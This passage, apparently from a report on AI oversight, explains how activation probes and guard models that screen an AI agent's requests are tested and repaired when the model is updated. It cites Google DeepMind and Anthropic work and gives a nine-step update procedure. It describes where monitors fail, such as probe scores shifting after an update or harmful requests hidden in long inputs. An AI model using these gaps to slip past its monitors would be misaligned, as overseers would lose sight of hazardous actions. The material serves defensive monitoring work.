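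Sandoval and Topcu tested this by adding new categories of harmful content to the traffic of Llama Guard 3. Of 100 trials, 79 ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median trial used 600 labels. Without the limit on labels, 87 would have ended in a repair. They carried out the fine-tuning step once. On its own, the fine-tuned guard model blocked too many harmless items in four of five runs, but it met the standard in all five after they refitted the small probes.

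The operator sets the limits before seeing any results, as in the rollout of monitor 4. The cap on attempts also gives staff a definite point to stop adjusting and do something more drastic.

The acceptance test is too small, though. With 300 labels, the measured share of unsafe items caught has a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the permitted fall. A repair can therefore pass by luck, and in 35 of the 79 successful trials the accepted version caught no more than the old one. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error. The operator should also compare every repair with the original standard, because if each repair became the new standard, four repairs could lower the share caught by 20 points without breaking the rule.

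The alarm suits common problems better than rare ones. In a separate test, it sounded in all 100 runs with a new category, but typically only once that category made up 11.5% of traffic. It also sounded in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. In the earlier example, 10 of a million daily actions were hazardous, and doubling that number would hardly affect a count of this kind.

The experiment changed the traffic but never updated a watched model, so the 79% can't be used to predict results after a model update. The loop is still useful for model updates, and its weakest part matters less because the operator knows the date of the update and can start with the audit.

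### What Google and Anthropic have published

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes activation monitors for a commercial model. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the monitors that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The team compared its probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it instructed to act as a guard model. The chosen probe had an error rate of 2.6% and Flash had 2.0%, on a weighted average that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Each missed 8.6% of short harmful requests, but the probe missed 26% of harmful requests spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%.

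Combining the probe and Flash worked best, with a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the 8% in the middle to Flash.

This combination can fail when the language model is updated. If the new model lowers the probe's scores, hazardous requests can fall below the middle range and never reach the guard model, so even a sound guard model can't catch them. The operator could also send the guard model a random 1% of the requests that the probe clears. But if there are 10 hazardous requests a day and the probe misses them all, the guard model would receive only one every 10 days on average. Testing the probe on stored examples of hazardous requests reveals the fault much sooner.

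New models often accept longer inputs, so tests of a monitor should include them. In Google's tests, a basic linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in very long ones. The probe Google chose, also trained on short prompts but better designed, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, and a company would have to repeat that expense for each model.

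The main text of the paper explains how to build and test the probes, but not who at Google approves a new probe or how the company coordinates its timing with a new Gemini model.

Anthropic has worked on both kinds of monitor. Sandoval and Topcu describe its 2025 constitutional classifiers as newly fine-tuned models. They describe another design from that year, which uses less compute, as linear probes on the monitored model's activations. By the reasoning above, a separate classifier can follow its own release schedule, but the probes have to follow the monitored model's. Kramár and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers also combined the two, and that the combination kept most of the larger classifier's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe. These descriptions of the designs don't establish how Anthropic approves or ships updates to either kind of monitor.

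### A procedure for each model update

The depot operator, or a supplier acting for it, could follow these steps whenever a new model arrives. The numbers are examples, and the operator should set its own limits before seeing any results.

1. Keep the current model and monitors in service. Record what is different about the new model, including its weights, compression, instructions, tools and maximum input length. Compression alone justifies a shorter check (steps 2 and 3), but any fine-tuning calls for the whole procedure.

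2. Run 10,000 stored harmless tasks through the new model and set the activation monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of them. Measure the false-alarm rate on a different 10,000.

3. Run 300 labelled examples of each hazard, such as false reports to mechanics or leaks of staff data, and include some very long inputs. If the operator tolerates a miss rate of 5%, the monitor may miss at most eight of the 300. A monitor that really misses 2% passes this test about 85% of the time. Judge each hazard separately.

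4. If the monitor fails, realign it, set the threshold again and repeat the tests. If it still fails, retrain it with labelled examples from the new model. Keep some labelled examples back for the final test, since a team that tries many repairs on the same 300 will eventually find one that passes by chance.

5. Test the guard model on the new model's own output. The agent can carry out practice tasks in a copy of the depot's systems, where no order reaches a supplier, while people label a sample of its messages and actions. If the guard model fails, repair it within a fixed number of attempts and labels.

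6. Test the spending cap, the permitted addresses and the account limits against the new model, without changing them.

7. Have approvers from outside the model team sign the depot's record of the whole configuration, including the new threshold. Each server should refuse to start with a combination that isn't on a signed record.

8. Release the new combination to a small group first, and compare its alarm rate with the rate in the tests. If the rate rises or falls outside its limits, return to the old model together with its old monitors.

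9. If no learned monitor passes, keep the old model. If the supplier is about to withdraw it, run the new one only with tools whose hazards the fixed limits can cover. The agent could then still order parts under the spending cap, but a mechanic would have to check its reports, and it would lose its access to the maintenance software until a monitor passed.
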